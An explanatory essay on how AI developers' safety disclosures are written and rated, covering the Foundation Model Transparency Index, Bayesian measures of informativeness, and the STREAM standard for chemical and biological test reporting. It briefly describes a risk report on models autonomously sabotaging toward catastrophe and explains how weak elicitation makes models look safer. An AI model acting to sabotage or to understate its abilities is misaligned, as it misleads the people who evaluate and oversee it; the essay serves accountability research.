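# Boilerplate and checkbox compliance in AI safety disclosures scored by presence indicators

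## AI safety disclosures and how outsiders rate them

Companies that build large AI models publish documents about the dangers of those models and the precautions they take. Researchers, governments and customers read the documents, and some outside groups score them, often by checking whether each expected item appears. Readers can still learn very little from a document that passes such a check. The following two passages, invented as examples, are each from a company's report on a new model.

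> We take biological risk seriously. Before release, our teams and outside experts tested the model extensively for biological risk, and we put appropriate safeguards in place.

> We gave the model 120 open-answer questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong. It answered 41% correctly (95% confidence interval 32% to 50%). Twelve virologists with doctorates averaged 58%. We had decided before the test that if the model scored 55% or more, we would treat it as able to give expert laboratory advice and add safeguards before release. We used a version of the model that does not refuse dangerous requests, gave it web search and up to an hour of computing time per question, and counted the best of five answers.

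Does the report cover biological risk? For both passages the answer is yes.

A reader can check the company's reasoning in the detailed passage. Even the top of the interval, 50%, is below the 55% that would have triggered safeguards, so the company's conclusion follows from its own rule. The reader can also object that twelve virologists is a small group, and that an attacker might give the model far more than an hour. The bare passage contains nothing to dispute, so readers trust the company as much or as little as they did before. A disclosure is informative to the extent that it should change a careful reader's estimate of the risk, in either direction. If the model had scored 70%, the detailed passage would have been just as informative and much more worrying.

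### What developers publish, and for whom

A safety disclosure is any document in which an AI developer tells the public about a model's risks and how the company handles them. The most familiar kind is the model report, released with a particular model. Developers call it a model card or a system card, names that once meant different things. NTIA's *AI System Disclosures* (2024), part of a US government study of AI accountability, defines a model card as a description of one model's intended uses, measured performance, training data and known limits, and a system card as a description of a whole product, which may combine several models. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities, treats the names as synonyms.

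Model reports vary widely in length. Some are brief, while Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with and without an extra layer of filters, runs to more than 200 pages, according to the review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. The same heading can also hold very different amounts of information. NTIA compared two model cards that Meta published in 2023, both of which include something on training data. The LLaMA card broke the data down by source, including the 4.5% that came from Wikipedia, while the card for its successor, Llama 2, mentioned only a "new mix of data from publicly available sources". NTIA added that such uneven documents make it hard to tell whether a developer is hiding something or does not know it.

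In a risk report, a developer makes a broader argument about how much risk its models or activities pose overall. Anthropic tried out this format in October 2025 with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. In it, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) considered whether the company's models might act on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe, and judged the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic released the report with an independent review by METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

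The company has since made the practice regular. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary rulebook for catastrophic risks, it commits itself to a risk report every three to six months, whether or not it has just released a model. Each report covers every model on public offer at the time, and some that only the company's staff use. It has to set out:

- the ways in which the models could cause a catastrophe
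- the test results and other evidence
- the precautions in place and how well they work
- an overall judgement of the risk, and why the benefits justify it

The chief executive and a designated officer approve the report and decide whether the assessment is good enough to go ahead on.

Anthropic published the first report under this policy in February 2026 and corrected it in August. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company admitted that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", meaning the systems on which contractors converse with its models. It now rates the risk its models posed in February as low, rather than very low as first published. Readers of the correction can see which way to revise their estimate of the risk, and why. In the later system card for Fable 5.1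 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as low, no longer very low, and refers to the August report for its reasons. The research organisation GovAI observed in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that all of this still depends largely on the company's own account of itself, but it thought the reports valuable and hoped that other developers would adopt them.

Developers also publish safety policies, which set out in advance what they will test for and how they will respond to the results. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with such a policy, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. California now requires large developers to publish one.

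According to NTIA, the readers of these disclosures include users, people affected by the systems, experts, other developers and regulators. McCaslin and colleagues stress that governments and outside experts need enough evidence to avoid both too much caution and too little, and enough warning to prepare defences before a dangerous ability arrives. This need is greatest when a developer lets anyone download a model, because nobody can recall it afterwards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement by scientists from thirteen countries, points out that the same assessments also determine whether companies put systems that cost billions of dollars into use.

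### Tests, baselines and thresholds

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would help cause severe harm, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen or breaking into a well-defended computer network. Many of these evaluations are benchmarks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as a standardised test on a fixed set of tasks, which makes it possible to compare systems. The 120 virology questions in the detailed passage would count as a benchmark. Developers also use other methods, such as uplift studies, in which some participants attempt a task with the model's help and others without it, and researchers compare how well the two groups do.

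A benchmark score means little on its own, because 41 per cent could be dismal or remarkable depending on the questions. A human baseline, the score that people with stated qualifications achieve on the same test, gives the reader a scale. McCaslin and colleagues point out that "expert" can cover people whose expertise has little to do with the threat, that small groups produce noisy averages, and that evaluators sometimes give the humans a shorter or altered version of the test to save money. The statement "The model scored below experts" may therefore be true without telling the reader how large the gap was or who the experts were.

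A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. Developers mostly describe these levels in words. A model crosses one of Anthropic's thresholds when it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. OpenAI has a similar threshold, but measures the help against what a novice could have done with the tools available in 2021.

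OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra that the model was its first to reach the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability, and that the company had significantly strengthened its protections as a result. One of the two ways to reach that threshold is to find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention" (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*).

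No list of questions measures that directly, so someone at the company has to decide which score on which test will count as evidence that a model has or has not crossed the line. The 55% in the detailed passage is one such cut-off. A test often gives stronger evidence in one direction than in the other. McCaslin and colleagues imagine a fairly easy multiple-choice test on laboratory problems, on which science undergraduates score 60%. A lower score is strong evidence of safety on this point, because a model that does worse than the undergraduates almost certainly cannot give expert help. A higher score shows only that the model passed an easy test, and the developer must look further. A reader who sees the score without the cut-off cannot tell which situation applies, or whether the developer set the rule beforehand or chose it to suit the result.

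### How weak elicitation makes a model look safer

Elicitation is the prompting, tools, fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) and computing time that testers use to bring out the most a model can do in a test. When testers do this badly, the score understates the model's abilities. A model with its safety training intact may refuse the questions, and the scorer marks each refusal as a failure, even though an attacker who got around the refusals could still reach the knowledge. A model without web search or enough time may fail at a problem it would solve with both. The developer then reports a low score, and readers take it as a sign that the model is harmless.

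Elicitation can greatly affect a model's measured capability. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI abilities, cites tests by METR in which changing the elicitation made much more difference than changing the model version. It calls a capability claim that omits the elicitation "really just a claim about a testing configuration". McCaslin and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which one model averages 47.3% under standard conditions, 52.6% with better supporting software, and 63.7% when it also has more computing time and can submit the best of five attempts. A company with a 60% cut-off would clear the model under standard conditions but add safeguards under the most generous ones.

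Scores can also be too high if a model saw the test questions during training, a problem that Bengio and colleagues call data contamination. But weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is, and more testing can only narrow the gap. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* states that the worst behaviour testers find is a lower bound on the worst the model could do. OpenAI accepts this in its safety policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which describes any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use.

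Testers fall short partly because of the labor involved. According to *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), a person can step in when a model gets stuck on something irrelevant, such as a CAPTCHA, but only in a small number of trials. This is impractical across hundreds of tasks, so large benchmarks tend to measure average performance, although the more pressing concern is the upper limit of what a model can do. That limit matters greatly for weapons, since one good answer may be enough to enable harm.

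Outside reviewers were able to question one of Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1 only because the company had published the resources given to both the human participants and the model. Before releasing the model, Anthropic tested whether it could replace the very rare expertise needed to design a new chemical or biological weapon, and concluded that it could not. One test involved modelling and designing RNA sequences. Human participants were told to spend no more than two to three hours on it. The model had two hours of tool use, a specialised processor and one million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* estimates that the tokens cost $50, that a suitable scientist earns $150 to $250 an hour, and that the humans therefore had two to ten times the model's resources. The reviewers suspected that the test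 had not drawn out the model's full ability, but could not be certain without more information, so they asked Anthropic to show how the score changes as the computing budget grows. They still agreed, on the public evidence, that the model probably fell short of the threshold.

### How outsiders score the documents

Raters score documents like these in two main ways. They can use presence indicators, which are yes-or-no items that a document satisfies if it contains a stated kind of information. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which compares AI developers' openness, consists of such items. They can also use graded criteria, which have more than two levels based on how adequate the information is. The STREAM standard of McCaslin and colleagues, for example, has full, half and zero marks.

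Counting which elements are present can hide differences between policies. A table in METR's survey of twelve safety policies records capability thresholds as present in nine. xAI and Microsoft have the same entry, although xAI relies heavily on numerical benchmarks and Microsoft prefers qualitative descriptions. METR prints extracts from the policies next to the count, so its readers can see this difference, which the totals alone don't show.

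Rating a disclosure is also different from rating the model. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a model report can meet their standard even if the tests it describes are highly flawed, as long as outsiders have enough information to find the flaws.

Boilerplate is text so general or widely shared that it tells readers little about the company or model it describes. Checkbox compliance means covering every required item in a form that satisfies the checker but tells the reader little. The bare passage on biological risk is boilerplate. A company that filled a 200-page system card with passages like it could get a yes on many items, the same result it could get by writing every page like the detailed passage. Anyone who relies on such ratings therefore needs to know when a high score shows that readers have learned something.

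## What a presence indicator records and what it leaves out

In symbols, a presence indicator is a rule r that takes a document d and returns r(d) = 1 if the document meets a stated condition and r(d) = 0 if it doesn't. A rating with n indicators is their sum:

score(d) = r₁(d) + r₂(d) + … + rₙ(d)

Scoring each condition loses information, and so does adding up the scores. A company that barely meets a condition gets the same 1 as one that far exceeds it, and a company that nearly meets it gets the same 0 as one that discloses nothing about it. The total doesn't show which conditions a document met. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) placed OpenAI and Stability AI one point apart, although OpenAI earned 7 of the 32 points for describing what went into its model and Stability AI earned 16.

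Bommasani and colleagues published a condition for scoring each of their 100 indicators, and some are much stricter than others. For the size of the training data, a company had to give a figure in proper units, to at least one significant digit. For data sources, it had to name them, and "sourced from the Internet" did not count. For hardware, it had to give both the type and the number of chips. But for capabilities, risks and mitigations (the steps a developer takes to reduce risks), a clear description of several was enough, even if it was incomplete. A company could also get the mitigations point by reporting that it did nothing to reduce the risks.

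So a presence indicator can require more than a keyword. The bare passage on biological risk quoted earlier would satisfy an item such as "the report discusses testing for biological risk", but it would have failed the Index's 2023 item on harmful uses, which required companies to publish precise measurements. Readers therefore have to check what an item required before drawing any conclusion from a score of 1.

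### Three editions of one index

Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and MIT run the Foundation Model Transparency Index. A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data that other people then adapt to many uses. For each company, the researchers pick one flagship model and check 100 indicators. In the original set, 32 cover what went into the model (data, labour, computing), 33 cover the model itself, and 35 cover how the company distributes it and how people use it. Two researchers score every indicator separately and settle disagreements by discussion. The company sees its scores and can contest them before publication.

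| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Indicators | original 100 | same 100 | revised 100 |
| Who compiled the information | the researchers | the companies | the companies for 7, the researchers for 6 |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Agreement between the two scorers | 85.2% | 85.3% | 89.4% |

Scores rose between the first two editions largely because the procedure changed. In 2023, the researchers searched the web for what each company had already published. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) instead asked companies to report on every indicator and allowed them to include information they had never made public. The average company released new information on 16.6 indicators, which added 14.2 points to the average score. AI21 Labs and OpenAI were each scored on the same model in both editions.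 AI21 Labs gained 50 points and published its first model card in the process, while OpenAI gained one point.

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that those two editions gave points on several indicators for disclosures "that were not useful". Their example is a developer that describes its language model as capable of "text generation", which is true of every language model. The old condition was "any clear, but potentially incomplete, description of multiple capabilities". Now a company has to give "a list of capabilities that were specifically optimized for during post-training", the later stage of training that turns a raw model into a product. This requires the developer to report a choice it made about this particular model, so a phrase that fits every model no longer earns the point.

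The researchers revised most of the Index with similar aims. Of the 100 indicators in the 2025 edition, 55 are new, 36 are reworded, split or merged versions of old ones, and 9 are unchanged. The researchers also tightened the standard for calling a test reproducible. In 2023 the scorers assumed that outsiders could reproduce any test on a standard benchmark, and they might accept a company's reasons why a test could not be repeated. In 2025 a company had to publish the code and prompts.

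Other conditions became easier to meet. A company now has to list only its five largest data sources instead of all of them. If it lacks some fact, such as how much electricity its cloud provider used, it can earn the point by saying so and naming the party that has the figure.

Scores for capabilities depended heavily on what the items required. Companies earned 62% of the available points in 2023 and 89% in 2024, but only 40% in 2025, when the set of items was different. Twelve of the thirteen companies in 2025 had published test results for their models' abilities, much as before. But only seven had disclosed a list of the abilities they had trained for, only two had released the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests, and none had adequately reported how far the test questions overlapped with the training data. A developer with a strong marketing reason to publish high scores can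 easily satisfy an item that only requires results to exist, and the additional items show what it left out.

### Why the fall in the average is hard to read

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's summary page, reports a 17-point drop from 2024. AI companies did become somewhat more secretive in that year and a half, but the drop overstates the change because the indicators, the companies, the models and the way of collecting information all changed too. Stanford University (2025) gave the same warning about the criteria when it announced the results.

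Much of the drop comes from the change in which companies were scored. The 2025 edition added DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney, which scored 32, 26, 14 and 14. It also left out the group behind the StarCoder model, which had led the 2024 table with 85. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell from about 55 to about 49, a drop of 6 points compared with 17 overall. Among those nine, IBM rose by 31 points and Writer by 16, while Mistral fell by 37 and Meta by 29.

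The remaining 6 points still combine the effects of new indicators and new procedures. All nine companies wrote their own reports in 2024, but in 2025 the researchers had to compile the reports for Anthropic and Mistral themselves. Across all thirteen companies in 2025, reports compiled by the researchers scored about half as high as those written by companies. Wan and colleagues think this is mainly because companies include facts that outsiders could not have found. For 59% of the items about data, labour and computing, only companies that wrote their own reports earned any point. The researchers add that companies unwilling to write a report may also be less open in general, so the gap does not measure the effect of the procedure alone.

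To find out whether companies were disclosing less, Wan and colleagues compared companies' disclosures under indicators that stayed the same, and found clear losses. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs had given the size of its training data, 1.2 trillion tokens, and then stopped. Meta had reported training on 16,000 chips of a stated type, but for its newer model it gave only the type and the total hours of use, not the number of chips. These comparisons are much better evidence of growing secrecy than the average score, because a reader can compare the old and new answers directly.

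The comparison also showed losses of detail that didn't change scores, since a yes-or-no rule can miss even large ones. In 2024 AI21 Labs reported that it had used 768 Nvidia A100 chips and 2,048 of Google's TPUv4 chips. In 2025 it reported about 1,500 processors for its newer model, a mix of three types split roughly 60 to 40 between Nvidia and Google. The 2024 answer is more useful for estimating how much computing power went into the model.

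### What agreement between scorers shows

In 2023 the two scorers gave the same mark in 85.2% of 1,000 cases. Some of that is luck, since two people who ignored the documents and handed out 1s at the same overall rate would still often agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is the agreement achieved beyond chance, as a share of the most that anyone could achieve beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

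Bommasani and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.67 in 2023, which by the usual convention counts as substantial agreement and implies that the scorers would have agreed about 55% of the time by chance. In 2024 the scorers disagreed on 206 of 1,400 marks, so agreement was 85.3%, nearly the same as in 2023. In 2025 they disagreed on 138 of 1,300, and agreement rose to 89.4%. The rise is consistent with more precise conditions, but the raw percentage would also rise if more of the answers were easy to score, such as plain refusals.

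These rates show that trained people can apply the rules consistently, but not that the rules identify anything worth knowing. Two scorers could agree every time that "text generation" is a clear description of a capability, even if readers learn nothing from it.

The marks also depend on what happens after the scorers have agreed. In 2023 eight companies contested an average of 8.75 marks each and gained an average of 1.25 points. They could cite only documents that were public by a fixed date. In 2025 companies could clarify, correct or add to their disclosures, and did so on an average of 18.9 indicators. Scores rose by 9.71 points on average, and by 19 for AI21 Labs. Almost a quarter of the final average of 40.69 was therefore added after the first marking, mostly through emails and calls with companies, though a few changes came from the researchers applying their standards more consistently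 across companies. A company with staff to spare for this correspondence has a clear advantage, and Wan and colleagues acknowledge that such effort strongly influences the scores.

### Informativeness as a change in probability

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, turns informativeness into arithmetic:

P(dangerous | passage) = P(passage | dangerous) × P(dangerous) ÷ P(passage)

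The bar means "given". The left side is the chance that a model is dangerous, given that its report contains a particular passage. The right side contains the chance that a dangerous model's report would include that passage, the chance that the model is dangerous before anyone reads its report, and the share of all reports that include the passage.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 new models are dangerous, so a reader starts with a 10% estimate that any given model is dangerous. Suppose also that developers offer only bare assurances, such as "we tested the model extensively and put appropriate safeguards in place". Such an assurance appears in the reports of 95% of the safe models and 80% of the dangerous ones, which is 855 safe models and 80 dangerous ones. A reader who sees the assurance therefore lowers the estimate from 10% to about 8.6% (80 of 935).

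Now suppose that every developer instead publishes a detailed test result with a cut-off fixed in advance. A model passes if it scores below the cut-off, as 90% of the safe models and 10% of the dangerous ones do. So 810 safe models and 10 dangerous ones pass, and the chance that a passing model is dangerous falls to 10 in 820, or about 1.2%. The remaining 90 safe and 90 dangerous models fail, and their developers publish those results in the same detail, but the chance that a failing model is dangerous is 50%.

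| What the report contains | Safe models (of 900) | Dangerous models (of 100) | Chance that the model is dangerous | Mark for "discusses testing" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare assurance | 855 | 80 | 8.6% | 1 |
| Silence, where most others give an assurance | 45 | 20 | 31% | 0 |
| Detailed passing result | 810 | 10 | 1.2% | 1 |
| Detailed failing result | 90 | 90 | 50% | 1 |

Three of the four reports get the same score, but the probability that the model is dangerous, given what each report says, is 8.6%, 1.2% and 50%. A scorer who checks only whether a report discusses testing cannot distinguish a model that looks safe from one that is as likely as not to be dangerous.

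The assurance is weak evidence because a developer can write it about almost any model. A passage's value as evidence depends on how often it appears for dangerous models relative to safe ones. That ratio is 0.84 for the assurance (80% to 95%) and 0.11 for the detailed passing result (10% to 90%). A passage with a ratio of 1 is uninformative, and the further the ratio is from 1 in either direction, the more informative the passage is. The ratio is the same for every reader who accepts the four percentages, whatever they believed beforehand. A pessimist who starts at a 50% chance that the model is dangerous would come down to about 46% after reading the assurance, or to 10% after reading the detailed result.

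Nobody knows these percentages for real safety disclosures, so the calculation cannot score an actual system card. But it does give readers a practical way to test any sentence in one. If the company would have written the same sentence about a dangerous model, the sentence is only weak evidence that the model is safe.

### Truth, test quality, completeness and length

A report can be honest, rigorous, thorough or detailed without being informative, though people often praise reports in these terms as if they all meant the same thing.

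A true statement can be uninformative. All 80 of the dangerous models in the example could come with literally true assurances, because their developers did run many tests and install safeguards they thought appropriate. False statements also weaken statements that would otherwise be informative. If some developers invented results, so that half of the dangerous models had a passing result, a pass would lower the reader's estimate only to 5.8%. Detail gives some protection, because an outsider who knows the questions, the tools and the scoring rule can try to repeat the test.

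Test quality affects the estimate through the same percentages. Suppose a report discloses that the testers gave the model no web search and counted every refusal as a failure to answer. A careful reader would then expect perhaps 70% of dangerous models to pass, so a passing result would lower the estimate only to about 8%, which is hardly better than the bare assurance. Even a full description of such a weak test provides little evidence about the model. The details are still useful, because without them a reader might have mistaken the result for strong evidence.

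A presence indicator also doesn't record whether a company behaves well. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a company could earn the Index's point on wages by disclosing that it pays its data labelers one cent an hour. A company that pays $20 an hour but doesn't disclose it would not earn the point. The Index measures what companies disclose, and the researchers warn against treating it as a measure of how responsibly companies behave.

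A report is complete if it covers every topic on some list, and a sum of presence indicators measures this well, even when the coverage is vague. A report on a single danger, with results and a cut-off, would score badly but could still greatly change a reader's view of that danger. It would give no evidence on the other dangers, though, and someone deciding whether to release a model needs evidence on all the serious ones.

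Length is the least reliable of these signs. Wan and colleagues found that company disclosures to the Index had become wordier over the years for two reasons. Some companies had begun to put the requested facts directly into their answers. IBM, for example, listed its model's scores on a safety test for each of seven harms, including 0.85 for explicit content and 0.81 for leaking personal information, instead of pointing to a technical report. Others had begun to write a sentence or two saying they would not answer, where they had previously left a blank.

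### The case for yes-or-no items

Presence indicators have advantages over an expert's overall judgement, even though a score of 1 can leave out a lot. The Index provides evidence for most of these advantages.

Each decision takes relatively little work. A scorer can check whether a report names its data sources without judging whether those sources were good. Evaluating how well a company tested its model for biological risk would require someone who knows virology and a long argument about standards. The 2025 edition still took the team a year, but it produced 1,300 marks on subjects ranging from carbon emissions to whistleblower protection, and few people could give an expert opinion on all of them.

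The decisions are also repeatable. Bommasani and colleagues chose 0-or-1 marks partly because a precise condition leaves less room for a scorer's personal judgment, and partly because simple items overlap less. The agreement rates support their reasoning. Fixed items also allow comparison over time. The clearest evidence that OpenAI and AI21 Labs had begun to withhold information came from unchanged items.

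Companies find it hard to dispute a presence indicator's score. A company can dismiss a rater's view that its report is superficial as a matter of opinion, but if the rater points out that the report omits the size of the training data, the company has to produce the figure or accept the 0. The scores contested in 2023 are a fair test of this, because companies could not add new facts. Their objections recovered about one in seven disputed points and mostly revealed misunderstandings about the definitions.

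Presence indicators are most useful for exposing omissions. Readers easily overlook what a long document leaves out, especially when the rest of it is impressive. A fixed list records a missing item as a 0 in a table, next to competitors' 1s. In 2023 no company scored more than 54 out of 100, but at least one company earned the point on 82 of the 100 indicators. A developer that called one of those 82 disclosures impossible would have had to explain how a rival made it.

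This pressure seems to have had some effect. AI21 Labs and Writer published the carbon emissions of their models for the first time in their 2024 reports. In 2025, eight of the thirteen companies described how they protect their models from theft, and Wan and colleagues attribute part of this to new disclosures that companies made for the Index. An earlier check looked at sixteen companies that had promised the US government they would take such precautions, and found no public description of the precautions from eleven of them.

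These advantages depend on companies caring about their scores, and fewer companies now cooperate. According to Stanford CRFM, the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. The researchers still scored six of the companies that refused. They did not score ten others, including Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia, so those companies' refusals are not recorded as 0s.

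Companies that do care may also seek points with little effort. Bommasani and colleagues foresaw in 2023 that developers might add minor facts under the easiest items, or collect points by stating that they would not share something. They also acknowledged rounding up when a disclosure seemed worth half a point. They therefore recommended using the Index alongside other measures. This is sensible and fits the arithmetic above, since a presence indicator is much better at finding reports that contain nothing on a subject than at ranking those that contain something.

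### When a 0 is more informative than a 1

In the invented example, the developer's assurance (scored 1) lowered the reader's estimate from 10% to 8.6%, but silence (scored 0) raised it to 31%. A 0 moves the estimate much more than a 1 on any item that almost everyone satisfies, because the reader already expects the assurance before opening the report. The possible estimates, weighted by how likely each is, must average out to the starting estimate. Here the reader has a 93.5% chance of ending at 8.6% and a 6.5% chance of ending at 31%, which averages to 10%. A nearly certain outcome can therefore move the estimate only slightly, and any large movement has to come from the rare one.

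The reverse is true of demanding items. In 2025 IBM disclosed information on six indicators that no other company satisfied, so a 1 on any of these distinguishes IBM, while a 0 only shows that a company is one of the other twelve. Indicators on which every company gets the same score can't be used to tell companies apart. All thirteen earned the points for publishing their terms of use and a log of changes to the model, and all thirteen missed the point on overlap between training data and test questions. That shared 0 is still useful to a legislator who wants to know what companies will not provide unprompted, but it gives a customer no reason to prefer one developer to another.

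A 0 is a warning about a particular model only if developers are more likely to stay silent when something is wrong. This is plausible for safety test results, since a developer with a good result has a strong reason to publish it, but much less plausible for an organisation chart. The company must also have disclosed nothing relevant. Some of the Index's 0s went to companies that had disclosed part of what the condition required. Others, at least in the first round of scoring, went to companies whose disclosures the scorers had overlooked or could not interpret. The gain of 9.71 points after companies replied in 2025 is a reason for caution about any rating that the company has had no chance to answer.

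A 0 is harder to explain away when the company used to satisfy the item. OpenAI had named its provider of computing power a year before it left the name out, so it had considered the question and known the answer. The omission probably reflected a decision.

A score of 0 does not record why a company withheld information. Anthropic gave the researchers the same stock sentence for 27 of the 100 indicators, saying that the information was proprietary. Google declined to disclose on 30, but for some of them it gave specific reasons. For instance, it explained that the exact amount of computation behind a model could help competitors and attackers work out how Google had built it. Both companies' answers score 0, although a reader can weigh Google's argument and perhaps reject it, while Anthropic's sentence would fit any question.

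## System cards checked for numbers, thresholds and elicitation detail

Several groups of researchers have read AI companies' model reports closely enough to tell vague passages from detailed ones. One of the strictest readings uses STREAM, a reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, and covers only tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons.

### What STREAM requires

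McCaslin and colleagues based their draft standard on faults they had noticed in recent model reports, then revised it using comments from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The final version has 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | Criteria | Example of what a report has to include |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | a sample question and answer |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | who wrote the answer key, and how anyone checked it |
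| Elicitation | 3 | which safeguards were active during the test |
| Performance | 3 | a margin of uncertainty and the number of runs |
| Baseline | 5 | how many people took the test, and their qualifications |
| Interpretation of results | 5 | which results would have changed the conclusion |

Each criterion lists the minimum information required, and most also list further information for full credit. A report that includes all of the minimum partially satisfies the criterion and earns half a point. It earns the full point if it also includes all or most of the further information. If any of the minimum is missing, it earns nothing, even if it includes some of the further information.

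At minimum, a system card must list the elicitation methods used on each test: how the testers prompted the model, how they sampled its answers, and whether it had tools or other supporting software. For full credit, the card must describe these methods in detail, including the limits on time or tokens and, if possible, examples of the prompts.

To meet the minimum for falsification conditions, a developer must state which results would have significantly changed its conclusion. For full credit, it must also disclose whether it registered this interpretation in advance, publicly or with a credible outsider. McCaslin and colleagues wrote a sample answer in which an imaginary company would have moved its model to a higher risk tier if at least three of five conditions held. These included the model scoring above the human experts' average on two or more benchmarks and improving novices' performance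 by at least 30 percentage points. Readers can compare the published results with such a rule to see how close the model came to the higher tier.

Information earns credit only if it is in the model report. A developer that uses a published benchmark but omits the human scores gets no credit for them, even though they are in the benchmark's paper. McCaslin and colleagues wanted readers to have all the evidence in one place, but under this rule a low mark can reflect careless compilation as well as secrecy. If a detail is too sensitive to publish, the developer can earn the credit with a statement from an independent body that has seen it.

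McCaslin and colleagues consider a report detailed enough for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion. Even a perfect score reflects only the quality of the reporting, not the quality of the tests.

### Three model reports from spring 2025

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM standard to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose reports that were among the most detailed of the time, so the results probably overstate how much the industry discloses. All three researchers had helped to write STREAM. The companies had published their reports before STREAM existed, so a missing detail can't count as a refusal to follow it.

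For most tests, two of the three researchers separately compared the text with each criterion, noted the relevant passages and wrote down a reason for the mark. All three then met to settle disagreements, nearly always by consensus. Only one researcher did the first reading for Gemini because time was short. Before finalising the marks, they sent them to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections. The procedure is careful, though Reed and colleagues accept that reasonable people could disagree with some of the marks.

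| Model report | Test | Criteria at least partly met | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | open-ended questions on laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 | 55% |
| o3 | long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4 | its best-reported test | 11 of 23 | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | its best-reported tests | 5 of 19 | 26% |

The denominators differ because no single test is subject to all 28 STREAM criteria. Three apply only to tests graded by people, three only to tests graded by another model, three only to tests with a human baseline, and two only to tests without one. If people grade a test and it has a human baseline, the three criteria for model grading and the two for missing baselines don't apply. That leaves 23, which is probably why Reed and colleagues give that total. A multiple-choice test needs no judgement in grading, so none of the six grading criteria apply. If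 it also has no human baseline, the three criteria for human baselines don't apply either, which leaves 19, the figure for Gemini's tests.

The counts can also overstate compliance because they include criteria that a report only partly met. With half a point for each partly met criterion, a count of 11 out of 20 could be worth between 5.5 and 11 points.

Each report had details that the others lacked. Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals for its virology results, which OpenAI and Anthropic did not, but it left out the human scores that they gave for the same test. Reed and colleagues therefore recorded the best mark that any report achieved on each of the 23 criteria. A developer that copied the best available practice on every criterion would get eight full marks, eight half marks and seven zeros, or 12 points out of 23. Companies could therefore improve a good deal by borrowing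 from each other, but none had yet published anything close to a complete report.

None of the three reports met the remaining seven criteria, including those on sample questions, elicitation and falsification conditions. The lack of sample questions matters most for private tests, which readers can't look up. Anthropic's report on Opus 4 gives results from a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons and the steps needed to make one. Readers can't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a procedure, or how detailed its answers had to be. Reed and colleagues suspect that developers withhold questions because they worry about spreading dangerous knowledge or about the questions leaking into training data. They argue that publishing one question with the pathogen's name blacked out would pose little of either risk, and that OpenAI had published redacted questions before.

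All three companies gave some basic information about elicitation, but not enough to meet the criterion. Reed and colleagues suggest that some details might help attackers or competitors. That is a fair reason to withhold a jailbreaking technique, but a much weaker one for omitting how many attempts the model had.

Anthropic came closest to making its rating falsifiable. It had published a threshold for each benchmark but did not explain how the results would combine into a higher or lower rating. OpenAI set "indicative thresholds" in advance and used them internally. Reed and colleagues accept that developers may have good reasons to weigh all the evidence together instead of following a fixed formula. They ask only that developers publish beforehand an indicative set of results that would suggest a substantially higher risk than expected. Developers could still change their minds, but readers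 would be able to see when they had done so.

### Two scores that mislead without context

The Virology Capabilities Test, made by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, asks a model to find what went wrong in laboratory procedures. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% in a format where the model picks one correct answer from a list. SecureBio recommends a much harder format, in which the model has to identify every correct answer. When SecureBio tested both models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Scores in the easier format may have hit a ceiling that hid this difference.

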